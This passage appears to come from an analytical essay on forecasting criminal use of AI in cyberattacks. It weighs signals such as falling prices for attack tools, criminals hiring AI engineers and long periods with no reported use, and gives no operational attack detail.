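|---|---|---|
| AI attack services get cheaper and customers keep buying them | More attackers can obtain skill they lack | Prices also fall when products don't work or models become cheaper to run |
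| Crews get smaller without earning less | More attackers keep the whole gain from a new method | A small crew may buy access or rent its tools |
| Criminals hire AI engineers | Skill is reaching people with an incentive | An advertisement may attract nobody suitable |
| Attacks on newly discovered flaws start to rise as fast as discoveries | Attackers have found a reason to use them | Investigators may simply be detecting more |
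| Attack frameworks become harder to detect | The chance of success against good defences has risen | Fewer detections may look like fewer attacks |
| Unconnected groups adopt the same new method within weeks | The method is easy to invent | They may have the same supplier or free framework |
| Skilled programmers struggle to find lawful work | More skilled people have a reason to turn to crime | Most of them never will |

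A forecast should account for the terms of job offers as well as their number. Advertisements that offer an AI engineer a share of each ransom should change the forecast more than those that offer a salary.

Prices are most informative when they come with evidence of repeat purchases. A $50 tool that the same customers pay for every month is a better sign of working AI than a $5,000 tool that appears in one advertisement. Falling prices for access to hacked networks should also change the forecast, because they make it cheaper for someone with a new AI method to try it on real victims.

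News reports deserve less weight. If almost every attack gets called "sophisticated", as Collier and Clayton observed, the word gives a forecaster no information. The same will be true of "AI-powered" once most attackers use AI for something.

A period without any reported use is also evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that five or 50 criminals have both traits, and keeps the 20 state teams in the model. If a year passes without a first use, the probability that there are 50 should fall from 50% to 29%. If investigators have only an even chance of noticing a first use, a year without reports should lower it only to 44%. The estimate should hardly change for methods that leave few traces, such as sorting stolen files on the attacker's own computer.
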